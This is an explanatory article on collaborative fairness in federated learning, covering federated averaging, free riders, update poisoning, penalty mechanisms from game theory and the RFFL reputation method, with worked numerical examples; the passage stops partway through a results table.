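# Collaborative fairness in federated learning

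## Federated learning, and what it means for it to be fair

Federated learning is a way for several parties to train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. The parties, called participants, may be phones, hospitals, banks or other companies. Each participant uses its own data to compute changes to the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It sends only these changes, called updates, to a central server that coordinates the work. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method and its name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), for tasks such as predicting the next word on a phone's keyboard. Hospitals and banks have since taken an interest, because confidentiality rules often stop them from pooling the records of patients and customers.

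Collaborative fairness, also known as contribution fairness, is the principle that a participant's reward should match its contribution. The reward is often a better or worse version of the model. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025), a critical review of 121 papers, describes a second aim for competing institutions, which is that no participant deliberately damages the model for the others. The standard method achieves neither aim, because every participant receives the same model regardless of its contribution and the server does not check the updates.

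### One round of federated averaging

The standard method is federated averaging. It runs in rounds, and among a handful of institutions one round goes as follows.

1. The server sends the current model to every participant.
2. Each participant trains its copy on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples, computes how each parameter should move to reduce the model's error on them, moves the parameters a little in that direction, and goes on to the next batch. It may pass through its whole dataset several times.
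3. Each participant sends the result back to the server.
4. The server averages the results, giving each participant a weight equal to its share of all the training examples. The average is the new model, and every participant receives it at the start of the next round.

In symbols, if participant k holds nₖ of the n examples and returns the parameters wₖ, the new model is

w = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (n_K/n)·w_K

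Suppose three hospitals hold 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 scans, so their weights in the average are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If they return values of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50 for one parameter, the server sets it to 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.30 = 0.44. This is closer to the largest hospital's value than the unweighted average, which is about 0.37.

McMahan and colleagues trained two models to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples, and then averaged their parameters. The average was a bad model when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it made much smaller errors on the full dataset than either model did alone. This is why every round begins with the server sending out a common model. Letting participants train for many steps between rounds also reduces communication. The method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a baseline in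 which participants synchronise after every step.

Weighting by data size gives an error on any example the same importance, whichever participant holds the example. It also gives large participants most of the influence. Carey and Wu (2025) point out in *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* that this is a drawback if those participants' data are poor. However, data size does not affect what a participant gets back.

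### Institutions, devices and the data they hold

Federated learning among phones and federated learning among institutions share this training loop but differ in most other ways. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, call the two settings cross-device and cross-silo. A cross-device project can involve up to ten billion phones or sensors. The server cannot address them individually, each will probably take part only once, and 5% or more of those in a round drop out, for instance because a phone is taken off its charger. A cross-silo project typically has between 2 and 100 organisations, which are almost always online and which the server can identify individually. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) gives the same range and adds that each organisation is expected to stay for the entire training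 process.

Collaborative fairness is mainly a concern in cross-silo federated learning. A server can track a participant's conduct only if it recognises that participant in the next round, and a bank that finds its share unfair can take its data and leave. In the cross-device setting, a phone's owner both supplies the data and uses the model, whereas a hospital supplies its patients' data and uses the model on them, so a poor model harms people who had no part in the negotiations.

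Data differ between institutions for many reasons. Some hospitals see more patients, and some diseases are more common in some regions. *Learning across diverse biomedical data modalities and cohorts* (Rajendran, Pan et al., 2024) describes how sites that use different scanners and protocols produce PET scans of different resolution, size and spacing between slices. Even very small differences in procedure can affect the data. An oncologist interviewed for *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025) mentioned how long technicians wait between injections of contrast dye before a CT scan. Statisticians call such data non-IID, meaning that the examples are not independent draws from one common distribution. With such data, a model can do well on average but badly at one hospital.

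Researchers have written a great deal about these differences in kind, but the practitioners in a study by Kuo and colleagues, who interviewed 21 people between May and September 2025, worried at least as often about differences in volume. Taik and colleagues connect the two, noting that data and computing power tend to be scarcest at institutions that serve minority populations or have weak infrastructure.

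### Reward by contribution, and no deliberate harm

When every participant receives the same model, the ones who gain most are often those who contribute least. A participant with little data, or poor data, could not have built a comparable model alone, while a participant with a large, clean dataset may already have one nearly as good.

The usual example comes from banking. *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* (Lyu, Xu and Wang, 2020) describes several banks that want to train a joint model to predict the credit scores of small and medium-sized firms. The largest bank has the most borrowers, so its data would improve the model most. But the smaller banks would receive the same model, could then judge borrowers as well as the large bank does, and might take some of its customers. The large bank therefore has reason to stay out, or to join and hold back its best data. It might take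 part fully if it received a better model than the others, in proportion to what it contributed.

This is a thought experiment, and the research that builds on it is rarely tested in practice. Of the 26 papers on collaborative fairness that Taik and colleagues reviewed, only one included experiments on data relevant to its motivating application. The interviews by Kuo and colleagues do support the worry behind the thought experiment. They found that federations tend to form among organisations of similar size, which agree to contribute about equally and share one model, under legal contracts that set penalties for violations. Participants and the companies that run such projects were not actively considering methods for scoring contributions. In the only real project where anyone had estimated contributions, academic researchers did so on a system separate from the participants' own network.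 Institutions thus handle the large bank's problem mostly by choosing their partners, which excludes the small institutions that would benefit most.

The extreme case of unequal contribution is the free rider, a participant that takes the shared model and contributes nothing useful. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *How to Democratise and Protect AI*, give an example with three parties. Party A has data and a model with 90% accuracy, party B has data and a model with 80% accuracy, and party C has neither. C sends random or carefully crafted updates that don't disturb the training, and at the end all three hold the same model. Some participants free ride to save computing costs or to protect their data. An honest participant with little data, or with data very different from the majority's, may also look useless to the others. Lyu, Li and colleagues consider it reasonable for the others to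 give such a participant a low rating or even isolate it. Taik and colleagues object that this penalizes a participant that has done nothing wrong for having little or unusual data.

Poisoning means sending manipulated data or updates that make the shared model worse. *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (Xu and Lyu, 2021) distinguishes targeted from untargeted attacks. In a targeted attack, the poisoner tries to cause a particular mistake. For example, it may train on images of the digit 1 labeled as 7 so that the model learns to confuse them. In an untargeted attack, the poisoner tries to cause general damage, and may multiply its update by −100. Plain averaging offers little protection. Suppose three participants of equal size would each honestly move a parameter by 0.1. If one sends −10 instead, the average movement is (0.1 + 0.1 − 10) / 3, or about −3.3, because the poisoned update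 far outweighs the two honest ones.

### Three kinds of fairness at three hospitals

Fairness has other meanings in federated learning, and a project can satisfy one while violating another. Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness*, list seven notions, some of which concern only how long participants wait for payment. Of the seven, performance fairness and group fairness most often conflict with collaborative fairness.

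Performance fairness requires the model to work about equally well for every participant, whatever each contributed. Researchers usually measure it by the variance of accuracy across participants. Because a model that is equally bad for everyone also has zero variance, *Fair Federated Medical Image Classification Against Quality Shift* (2025) states the goal as uniformly high performance. Group fairness requires the model to work about equally well for different groups of people, such as women and men, or patients of different ethnic origins.

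Carey and Wu describe three hospitals in one network that train a model to distinguish types of brain tumour in MRI images. Hospital A is rural and sees too few patients to train a good model alone. Hospitals B and C are in large cities. The figures below are invented to show how the principles differ.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
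| Share of patients from a minority group | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Standalone accuracy (own data only) | 70% | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy if all receive the same model | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy if rewards follow contributions | 78% | 90% | 90% |

If all three hospitals receive the same model, performance fairness holds exactly but collaborative fairness fails, because hospital A gains 20 points of accuracy and the hospitals that supplied most of the data gain 5 each. If the server gives hospital A a weaker version, collaborative fairness holds, but performance fairness fails because hospital A's model is 12 points less accurate than the others'. Group fairness also fails, even if each version is equally accurate for all patients within a hospital. Half of the network's minority patients go to hospital A, so the diagnosis is right for 84% of minority patients and 89.7% of the others. Hospitals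 B and C gain no accuracy from the change, only an advantage over hospital A, which would matter a good deal to competing banks but should matter very little inside one hospital network.

Performance fairness does not guarantee group fairness either. If each hospital treats as many women as men, the shared model could be right for 90% of patients at every hospital, but for 94% of the men and only 86% of the women. Taik and colleagues note that correcting such a gap may lower overall accuracy.

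Which principle should win depends partly on why hospital A lags, and Carey and Wu consider four cases. If A has few patients because it is rural, they would have the network help its weakest member, in line with the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst off. If A has poor scanners because it receives less funding, they would aim for equal performance. If A had the same money as the others but chose to spend less on good images, rewarding B and C more is defensible. If every hospital did its best but sees different tumours, the sensible goal is the highest overall accuracy. A's contribution score could be equally low in the first three cases, because it measures how much A's data help, regardless of the reason for the shortfall.

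Participants' interests also affect which kind of fairness they prefer. Xu, Nanda and Liang (2023) observe in *Designing Incentive Mechanisms for Fair Participation in Federated Learning* that participants with abundant resources typically favour rewards based on contribution, while those with fewer resources favour equal outcomes.

### The correlation between contribution and reward

To test whether a method achieves collaborative fairness, researchers need a number. The standard one, which Lyu, Xu and Wang proposed, is the Pearson correlation coefficient between participants' contributions and their rewards. For N participants with contributions v₁, …, v_N and rewards u₁, …, u_N it is

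ρ = Σ (vᵢ − v̄)(uᵢ − ū) / ((N − 1)·sᵥ·sᵤ)

where v̄ and ū are the means and sᵥ and sᵤ the standard deviations. The result lies between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means that rewards rise in a straight line with contributions, and a negative value means that those who contribute more tend to get less.

Xu and Lyu illustrate the correlation between contributions and rewards with three participants whose contributions are [1, 2, 10]. Rewards of [2, 3, 4] put the participants in the right order, but the third contributed ten times as much as the first and gets only twice the reward. The contributions differ from their mean by −3.33, −2.33 and 5.67, and the rewards from theirs by −1, 0 and 1. The products of these differences add up to 9. Dividing by 2 × 4.93 × 1 ≈ 9.87, where 4.93 and 1 are the sample standard deviations, gives a correlation of 0.91. Rewards of [2, 4, 20] are exactly double the contributions,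 so the correlation is 1.0.

Researchers usually measure a participant's contribution by its standalone accuracy, the test accuracy of a model that it trains on its own data alone. They measure its reward by its final accuracy, the test accuracy of the model it holds when the project ends. Standalone accuracy does not depend on the federated method, so researchers can use it to compare several methods. Lyu, Xu and Wang justify it by observing that participants with higher standalone accuracy generally contribute more. But it measures what a participant can do alone, which may differ from what it adds to the others. Measures such as the Shapley value, a participant's average marginal contribution over all orders in which the participants could join, address what it adds.

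In the hospital example, contributions of [70, 85, 85] and rewards of [78, 90, 90] have a correlation of exactly 1, although hospital A's patients get a much worse model. One of the measure's several flaws is that it is undefined when all the hospitals get the same shared model, because the formula divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is then zero.

A high correlation also doesn't show whether participants had any reason to be honest. To study that, researchers use game theory, especially the Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which no participant can do better by changing only its own strategy. Honest training by every bank is a Nash equilibrium if no bank could gain by sending a manipulated update while the rest stay honest, for example by spoiling its rivals' models to win customers.

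## Why competing participants sabotage each other, and penalties that stop them

A bank that trains a model with its competitors wants a good model for itself, but it also profits when theirs are bad. Under federated averaging, it can pursue both aims by sending a distorted update and then subtracting its own distortion from its copy of the server's average. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2023) analyzes what happens when every participant reasons this way. In the simplest case, the participants ruin the average, and collaboration gives them nothing they could not have learned alone. The paper then proposes penalties that make honest updates each participant's best choice.

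### The competitive learning game

In the simplest case, participants estimate an average instead of training a model. Each of N participants holds a sample of n measurements and wants to estimate μ, the mean of a whole population, such as the average share of their loans that small firms repay. Participant i can use the mean of its own sample, x̄ᵢ, which has an expected squared error of s² = σ²/n + σ⋆², called its own-data error. The first term arises because the sample is finite, and the second because the participant's customers differ somewhat from the population. If everyone sends an honest sample mean and the server averages them, the expected squared error falls to s²/N.

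The game has three steps.

1. Each participant sends the message mᵢ = x̄ᵢ + αᵢξᵢ + bᵢ. Here ξᵢ is random noise with mean zero and expected squared size 1, αᵢ sets the strength of the noise, and bᵢ is a deliberate shift, or bias. An honest participant chooses αᵢ = bᵢ = 0.
2. The server returns m̄, the average of the messages.
3. Each participant swaps its own message in the average for its true sample mean, so that its own attack does not affect it. Its final estimate θᵢ gives weight βᵢ to its own sample mean and weight 1 − βᵢ to the corrected average. A larger βᵢ is a stronger defence against the others' attacks.

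Participant i's reward is

Rᵢ = (1/(N−1)) · Σ_{j≠i} ‖θⱼ − μ‖² − λᵢ · ‖θᵢ − μ‖²

The sum is the rivals' average squared error, which the participant wants to increase. The other term is the participant's own squared error, weighted by λᵢ. At λᵢ = 1 the participant cares equally about both, and at λᵢ = 0 it cares only about increasing its rivals' error.

Suppose five participants draw from identical distributions, and each would have a squared error of 1 using only its own data. If all are honest, each ends with an error of 0.2. If one participant adds noise of squared size 4 to its message, each rival receives the noise at a fifth of its strength, because each message has a weight of one fifth in the average. Each rival's squared error then rises by 4/25 = 0.16, to 0.36, while the cheater's stays at 0.2.

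The rivals can defend themselves by giving more weight to their own data, but this helps little. The best β against this noise is 1/6, which lowers their error from 0.36 to 0.33 and undoes only a sixth of the damage. If the noise had squared size 400, they would put 95% of the weight on their own data and end with an error of 0.96, nearly the same as if they had never joined.

The best β stays below 1 however strong the noise, because even a very noisy average of other people's data contains some information. As long as rivals give the average any weight, the cheater can hurt them more by adding more noise, without any loss to itself. Dorner and colleagues prove from this that the game has no Nash equilibrium in which every participant's manipulation is finite, even if participants can randomise between strategies. Equilibria exist only "at infinity", where at least one participant has made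 the average worthless.

Infinite noise is unrealistic because a participant that sends an absurd number would be detected, so Dorner and colleagues also solve the game with a cap on the noise and no bias. At every equilibrium, all participants add as much noise as the cap allows. In the example, with a cap of squared size 4, each gives a weight of 4/9 to its own data and ends with an error of 0.56, almost three times the 0.2 it would have if all were honest. No participant gains an advantage over the others, and if they all care more about their own accuracy than about their rivals' errors (λ above 1), all are worse off than if everyone had been honest. Yet none can improve its position by stopping alone. Collaboration still has some value, because the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N as the number of participants N grows.

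### Charging participants for messages far from the average

The server cannot check whether a message is honest, because it knows neither μ nor anyone's data. It does have the other messages. Economists face the same problem when they pay people for opinions that nobody can verify, and one of their solutions is peer prediction, which ties each person's payment to how the answer compares with other people's answers. Dorner and colleagues apply this to updates and charge each participant in proportion to the squared distance between its message and the average:

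pᵢ = C · ‖mᵢ − m̄‖²

The constant C sets how severe the penalty is. Honest messages also differ from the average, so even a fully honest group would keep paying the server. To prevent this, the server passes each participant's penalty on to the others in equal shares, and participant i's net payment becomes

p′ᵢ = C · ‖mᵢ − m̄‖² − (C/(N−1)) · Σ_{j≠i} ‖mⱼ − m̄‖²

All net payments add up to zero, and an honest participant among honest participants expects to pay nothing.

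The right size for C follows from comparing what noise of squared size α² earns with what it costs.

- **Gain.** The noise raises each rival's squared error by at most α²/N², and the reward rises by the same amount.
- **Own penalty.** The noise moves the cheater's message by its full strength and the average by 1/N of that, so the distance between them grows by (N−1)/N of the noise. The penalty rises by C·α²·(N−1)²/N².
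- **Refund.** Because the average has moved, each rival's message now lies further from it too, and each rival's penalty rises by C·α²/N². The cheater's share of these extra penalties comes to C·α²/N².

The net cost is C·α²·((N−1)² − 1)/N². Both the gain and the cost are proportional to α², so the size of the noise cancels out, and cheating loses money at every noise level when

C > 1 / ((N−1)² − 1)

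In the example with five participants and noise of squared size 4, the gain from cheating is 0.16 and the net cost is C·4·15/25 = 2.4C, so cheating is no longer profitable once C reaches 1/15. With ten participants the threshold falls to 1/80, because each participant has less influence on the average but its deviation remains just as detectable. With two participants the mechanism fails, because two messages are always equally far from their average and the payments therefore cancel.

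The same comparison works for a deliberate bias, provided that the others send unbiased messages. So above the threshold, it is a Nash equilibrium for every participant to send its true sample mean and trust the shared average completely (β = 0). The server only needs to know the number of participants to set C.

Penalties could also drive participants away, but Dorner and colleagues prove that a participant still benefits from joining if there are more than two participants, the others are honest, and λᵢ > N/(N−1)², which is 0.31 for five participants. This condition is stricter than necessary. In the example, a participant that joins has an error of 0.2, as do its rivals, for a reward of 0.2 − 0.2λ. If it stays out, its error is 1 and the other four have an error of 0.25, for a reward of 0.25 − λ. Joining is better whenever λ exceeds 0.0625, so only a participant that cares almost exclusively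 about harming its rivals would stay out.

Other equilibria exist in which participants lie. For example, if all of them shifted their messages by the same amount, the average would shift too and nobody would stand out. Dorner and colleagues think such outcomes are unlikely because participants would have to agree on a particular lie. They also prove that honesty gives the highest total reward of all equilibria when every λᵢ is at least 1. Explicit collusion is a more serious problem, because a group large enough to move the average noticeably would lower the penalty of each of its members. The proofs do not cover this case.

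Setting the penalty is difficult in practice because it must be in the same units as the reward. If one unit of squared error is worth €1 million to each of the five banks, the threshold is about €67,000 per unit of squared distance. The banks would have to agree on that valuation beforehand, and cheating would again be profitable for a bank that values accuracy at far more than the agreed sum.

### Paying with accuracy instead of money

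Where participants cannot put a price on accuracy, the server can take its payment in accuracy. In this version it sends each participant its own noisy copy of the average:

m̄ + √C · ‖mᵢ − m̄‖ · εᵢ

Here εᵢ is fresh random noise with mean zero and expected squared size 1. The further a participant's message is from the average, the noisier the answer it receives. The noise adds C‖mᵢ − m̄‖² to the answer's expected squared error, the same quantity as the money penalty. The threshold now depends on how much a participant values its own accuracy, and becomes C > 1/(λᵢ(N−1)² − 1), with λᵢ above 1/(N−1)². For five participants with λ = 1, it is again 1/15.

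Earlier versions of the paper wrongly stated that honesty is then an equilibrium without further conditions. An attempt to use a large language model to formalise the results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, exposed the mistake. The proof did not cover a participant that ignores the server. By setting β = 1, such a participant relies entirely on its own data, so noise in the server's answer can no longer hurt it. It can then add unlimited noise to its own message, which increases everyone else's error without bound, while its own error stays at the level it gets from its own data alone.

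In the example with λ = 1 and C = 0.1, a participant has an error of 0.27 when everyone is honest. If it ignores the server's average, its error rises by 0.73 to 1. But each unit of squared noise it sends adds 1/27.5 to its rivals' errors, so squared noise above about 20 harms them enough to outweigh that increase. A monetary penalty prevents this, because the participant has to pay whether or not it uses the average.

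The corrected theorem adds the assumption that participants always give the server's answer some minimum weight. Precisely, it requires

βᵢ < 1 − 1/√(C·λᵢ·(N−1)²·(1+C))

Within this limit, it is a Nash equilibrium for participants to send honest messages and use a small amount of self-reliance, β = C/(1+C). Some self-reliance is sensible because even honest participants receive slightly noisy answers. Dorner and colleagues point out that increasing C can bring the limit arbitrarily close to 1, so the mechanism works for any participants that are committed to improving their own estimate at least a little.

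However, their formulas imply that a larger C increases each participant's error at the honest equilibrium. That error is s²·(1/N + C)/(1 + C), which approaches the error from using only the participant's own data as C grows. Suppose the designers want to deter participants that may put up to 90% of the weight on their own data.

| Participants (own-data error 1, λ = 1) | Honest error, no mechanism | Honest error at the minimum C | Honest error if the limit on β is 0.9 |
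|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.058 |

With fifty participants, the protection triples the error, but collaboration is still far better than working alone. With five, a realistic number for a consortium of banks or hospitals, almost none of the benefit remains. For small groups, the noisy answer is therefore a good deterrent only if the designers can count on every participant wanting the result.

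### Penalties over many rounds of training

Training a model takes many rounds, and a small distortion in one round carries over into later ones. Dorner and colleagues extend the game to stochastic gradient descent, in which participants send gradients, updates computed from a single batch, and the server moves the model along their average. In round t, a participant sends its true gradient estimate plus noise of strength α_t. Its penalty is C_t times the squared distance from the average in that round, and the server again passes the penalties on to the others. The reward can be almost any function of the participants' final losses (the model's error on the training objective), as long as small changes in the losses cause only small changes in the reward.

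Under these rules a participant's best choice always satisfies

α_t ≤ 8·L·L_U·N / (C_t·(N−2)·m·√(T+η))

whatever the others do. L is the greatest slope of the loss, L_U measures how strongly the reward reacts to the losses, m is the smallest curvature of the loss, T is the number of rounds and η is a constant from the schedule of step sizes. The designers can push the noise below any level ε they choose by making C_t large enough, but the theorem does not guarantee that it reaches zero. The proof bounds the gain from noise by something proportional to its strength, whereas the penalty grows with the square of its strength. For strong noise the penalty wins, and for very weak noise the gain could still be larger. With the noise below ε, the model's remaining error shrinks in proportion to (1 + M + ε²)/(NT), where M bounds the randomness of honest gradients. Honest training has the same rate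 without the ε².

The assumptions are much narrower than federated learning in practice. The loss must be strongly convex (bowl-shaped with a single lowest point), which neural network losses are not. All participants draw fresh examples from the same distribution in every round. Attacks consist only of unbiased random noise, and participants set its strength for all rounds before training starts.

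To test whether the penalties also work outside these assumptions, the researchers simulated training on two datasets. FeMNIST contains about 818,000 handwritten digits and letters by 3,597 writers, each of whom served as a participant. The other dataset consists of Twitter messages, which the model had to classify by sentiment. In each of 10,650 rounds, three randomly chosen writers sent gradients. When everyone was honest, the models reached 86% accuracy on FeMNIST and 68% on the Twitter data. In the main test, a third of the writers added noise of a fixed strength, and the researchers then calculated what this would have earned those writers at various penalty levels. The calculation included only the damage to the final model and the payments, so the simulated cheaters had no interest in a good model.

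| | FeMNIST | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Noise strength | 9 | 5 |
| Resulting increase in loss | 0.042 | 0.079 |
| Largest penalty constant C | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| Total payment that 90% of honest writers stay below, at that C | 0.006 | 0.034 |

Without penalties, adding more noise earned a higher reward. With large enough penalties, the best noise level was close to zero on both datasets. On FeMNIST, a penalty constant of 0.00005, a quarter of the largest one, made noise of strength 9 unprofitable, and honest writers were penalized very little. Noise did more damage on Twitter, so deterrence required a larger constant, and one honest writer in ten was penalized more than 0.034, over 40% of the damage that cheaters could do at strength 5. The FeMNIST figures for strong noise deserve some caution because above strength 6, training regularly broke down numerically in at least one of the ten runs.

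The same team tested a common defence in which the server takes the median of the gradients instead of the mean, because extreme values affect the median less. The median reduced the effect of a given amount of noise, but cheaters could do as much damage as before by adding more. When the team measured penalties from the median, cheating again became unprofitable. It makes sense to use both, because a robust way of combining updates limits the harm each one can do and a penalty removes the incentive to cheat.

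### Payments between neighbours, without a server

All of this relies on a server that collects messages and handles payments. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (Chen and Wang, 2026) studies a setting without a server. Each participant keeps its own copy of the model, exchanges parameters with a few neighbours, mixes their copies with its own and then takes a gradient step.

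Chen and Wang also consider a motive that Dorner and colleagues leave out. A participant may want the model to fit its own data better without wishing to harm the others. It can do this by multiplying its gradients by some factor a greater than 1. When participants are estimating a common mean, the result is then a weighted average that counts the cheater a times. With five participants and a = 3, the squared distance between the result and the cheater's own mean falls to (5/7)² = 0.51 of what it would be if everyone were honest. The average squared error across the network rises by (2/7)² = 0.08 times the squared distance between the cheater's mean and the overall one. Chen and Wang allow a participant to amplify its gradients, add noise, or do both, and to choose afresh in each round.

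Their payment depends on how abruptly a participant's parameters change. For each participant i, both it and its neighbour compute

Δᵢ = ‖θᵢ,ₜ₊₁ − 2θᵢ,ₜ + θᵢ,ₜ₋₁‖²

which is the squared difference between its latest step and the step before. In each pair, the participant with the larger value pays the other C_t times the difference. If the values are 0.05 and 0.02, for instance, it pays 0.03·C_t. Both neighbours already have all the parameters they need, so each can verify the bill, and every payment goes directly from one participant to another. The reason for comparing successive steps is that in honest training they resemble each other more and more, so a manipulated gradient stands out more clearly against the difference between two steps than against the steps themselves.

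Chen and Wang prove that, if a participant's neighbours are honest, its profitable manipulations shrink towards zero over time and its total gain from cheating stays below a fixed bound, even if training never ends. The total is bounded because the gain possible in round t falls roughly like 1/t^(v+r), where the designers choose exponents v and r that sum to more than 1. They criticise the penalties of Dorner and colleagues because the possible gain under them can keep accumulating over the rounds. Chen and Wang's results also cover losses that are convex but not strongly convex, and the model converges to the exact optimum despite the manipulation.

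These guarantees slow learning and require larger payments. For strongly convex losses, the squared distance to the optimum shrinks like 1/T^v with v below 2/3, whereas the error in the server version shrinks like 1/T. The payment constant that the proof requires grows, in the long run, faster than the number of rounds. Chen and Wang acknowledge that stronger protection means higher payments, which may put some participants off. Unlike Dorner and colleagues, they do not prove that joining remains worthwhile.

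The experiments tested the mechanism on FeMNIST and on predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays, using five participants in a ring with different kinds of data. Two of them cheated. Without payments, the cheaters gained by amplifying their gradients or adding noise, and the group's models got worse. A large enough payment constant made honesty their best choice and reduced the loss of accuracy. However, the constant in the FeMNIST accuracy comparison was 100·(t+1)^0.08, which less than doubles over a thousand rounds, while the proof requires growth of about t^1.06. The results are therefore encouraging, but for a weaker payment than the theorems cover.

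### Saboteurs who don't care, and honest participants who pay

All the guarantees in this section concern participants that respond to incentives. A monetary penalty can deter even a participant with λ = 0 if it cares about losing money, but not an attacker willing to lose any amount of money to wreck the model. The noisy answer does not deter an attacker that has no use for the model. Chen and Wang concede that, under the payments between neighbours, a malicious participant could collect money from the others by always sending very small gradients. The server has to recognise and exclude such attackers, for example by filtering updates according to reputation.

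The restriction to prearranged noise is a more worrying gap when competitors are rational. A real competitor could track how much the others' gradients differ and hide its noise in rounds where they differ widely. It could also mount a targeted attack of the kind Xu and Lyu describe, which neither the many-round server version nor the payments between neighbours cover.

Honest participants can also end up paying penalties. The game assumes that everyone has the same number of examples and that nobody can tell in advance whether its data are unusual. Suppose that in the group of five, one participant has only a quarter as much data as each of the others, so its own-data error is 4 instead of 1. Its honest message will usually lie further from the average than the others' messages do, and its expected penalty is 1.8C, or 0.12 at the threshold of C = 1/15. The four larger participants receive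 that money. Weighting the average by sample size would not help, because the small participant's message would then lie even further from it.

The penalty also falls on honest participants with unusual data. Suppose again that all five participants have equal amounts of data, but one serves a population whose true mean differs from the others' by 2. If it reports honestly, it expects to pay 2.4C, the same as the cheater who added noise of squared size 4, because the server sees only the distance between reports, which is the same in both cases. A participant that knows its data are unusual also has a reason to lie, since reporting a value closer to the others' would lower its penalty. If the others' value is the right one, that saving outweighs the help the lie gives its rivals once C exceeds 1/15, which is also the level that deters cheating.

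Dorner and colleagues recognise that these payments depend partly on luck and that participants with unusual data may stay away, although a model may need their data to work well for everyone. They advise keeping C as low as possible, using the penalties only among firms, and first making sure that the firms' data plausibly come from a common distribution. Keeping C low is hard for neural networks, because no theorem gives a suitable value and the designers have to find one by experiment. Requiring a common distribution rules out many groups of hospitals.

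Chen and Wang's payments may be gentler in this respect, because they depend on how much a participant's own steps change rather than how far it is from the group. A hospital whose gradients differ consistently from the others' would owe little for that difference. A hospital with few patients would still have erratic gradients and would probably pay.

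## Reputation scores that remove harmful and idle participants

Penalties do not deter every saboteur, so the server also needs a way to recognise harmful updates and exclude their senders. Xu and Lyu's 2021 method, Robust and Fair Federated Learning (RFFL), does this with a reputation score that the server keeps updating for each participant. The score also determines how much of each round's progress a participant may download, so it serves both aims of collaborative fairness. The server needs no validation set (held-out data for measuring model quality) because it compares each update with the group's combined update.

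### One round of RFFL

Every participant starts with a reputation of 1/N, where N is the number of participants. A round then has six steps.

1. Each participant computes an update uᵢ on its own data and sends it to the server.
2. The server rescales every update to the same length γ and adds them up, weighting each by its sender's reputation from the previous round: u = Σ rᵢ · γ · uᵢ/‖uᵢ‖.
3. It computes the cosine similarity between each update and this aggregate, sᵢ = (u · uᵢ)/(‖u‖·‖uᵢ‖). The value is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.
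4. It blends the result into the old reputation, rᵢ ← 0.95·rᵢ + 0.05·sᵢ, and rescales all reputations so that they sum to 1.
5. It permanently removes every participant whose reputation is below 1/(3N).
6. It sends each remaining participant a part of the aggregate, which is larger for those with higher reputations.

Rescaling the updates removes the advantage of sending a very large one. Suppose two of twelve participants multiply their updates by −100, and the ten honest updates point the same way. After rescaling, the attackers cancel out only two honest updates. The aggregate is two thirds as long as it would be if everyone were honest, but it still points in the right direction. The drawback is that data size no longer counts, so a hospital with 6,000 scans starts with the same weight as one with 1,000 and can gain a larger weight only through its reputation.

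The threshold of 1/(3N) is a third of an equal share. If similarities stay constant, each participant's reputation settles at its similarity divided by the sum of all similarities. The server therefore eventually removes anyone whose similarity is below about a third of the group's average. An honest hospital with rare data can be among those removed.

### Twelve participants, two of them idle

Suppose ten honest participants always have a similarity of 0.8, and two free riders send random noise with a similarity of 0. All twelve start with a reputation of 1/12, and the threshold is 1/36, or about 0.028. Before rescaling, the reputations in each round sum to 0.95 + 0.05 × 10 × 0.8 = 1.35. A free rider's reputation is therefore multiplied by 0.95/1.35 ≈ 0.70 each round.

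| After round | Idle participant | Honest participant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.088 |
| 2 | 0.041 | 0.092 |
| 3 | 0.029 | 0.094 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.096 |

The server removes both free riders in round four. In Xu and Lyu's experiments, free riders were removed within five rounds. Real noise takes slightly longer to detect because it is part of the aggregate, which gives it a small positive similarity to the aggregate. The server would remove poisoners whose updates point the opposite way, with a similarity of −0.8, in round two.

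The newest round supplies 30% of the total despite the weight of 0.95 on the past, because new similarities of 0.8 are much larger than old reputations of about 0.08. Without the rescaling, an idle participant would last 22 rounds. Removal speed also depends on group size. Removing one idle participant from a group with four honest ones takes eight rounds, so a small consortium of banks would need different settings to react as quickly.

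### Paying with part of the update

To reward participants, RFFL uses top-K sparsification, which means keeping only the K largest entries of an update, ignoring their signs, and setting the rest to zero. For a model with D parameters, participant i's quota is

K = D · rᵢ / (highest reputation)

Suppose the model has six parameters and the aggregate is [0.50, −0.02, 0.30, 0.04, −0.40, 0.10]. The participant with the highest reputation receives all six entries. A participant with half that reputation has a quota of three and receives [0.50, 0, 0.30, 0, −0.40, 0]. The server also subtracts the participant's own weighted update, because the participant adds its full update to its own model.

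In this example, a participant with half the quota receives much more than half the reward, because the missing entries were small and the three that remain account for 98% of the aggregate's squared length. The accuracy a participant loses therefore depends on how unevenly the update is spread over the parameters, which the quota formula ignores. Sparsification also makes the participants' models drift apart, whereas in federated averaging they start each round from the same parameters. Later model-reward methods allocate the model differently.

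### Accuracy and fairness in the 2021 tests

Xu and Lyu tested RFFL on tasks that were small even at the time: recognising handwritten digits (MNIST), sorting tiny photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10) and classifying the sentiment of short texts. They divided the images in three ways, giving participants equal shares, datasets of very different sizes, or datasets of equal size with different numbers of classes. The table shows the results for ten participants, with accuracy averaged over participants. Correlation is the Pearson coefficient between standalone and final accuracy.

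| Data | Standalone accuracy | Accuracy, averaging | Accuracy, RFFL | Correlation, averaging | Correlation, RFFL |
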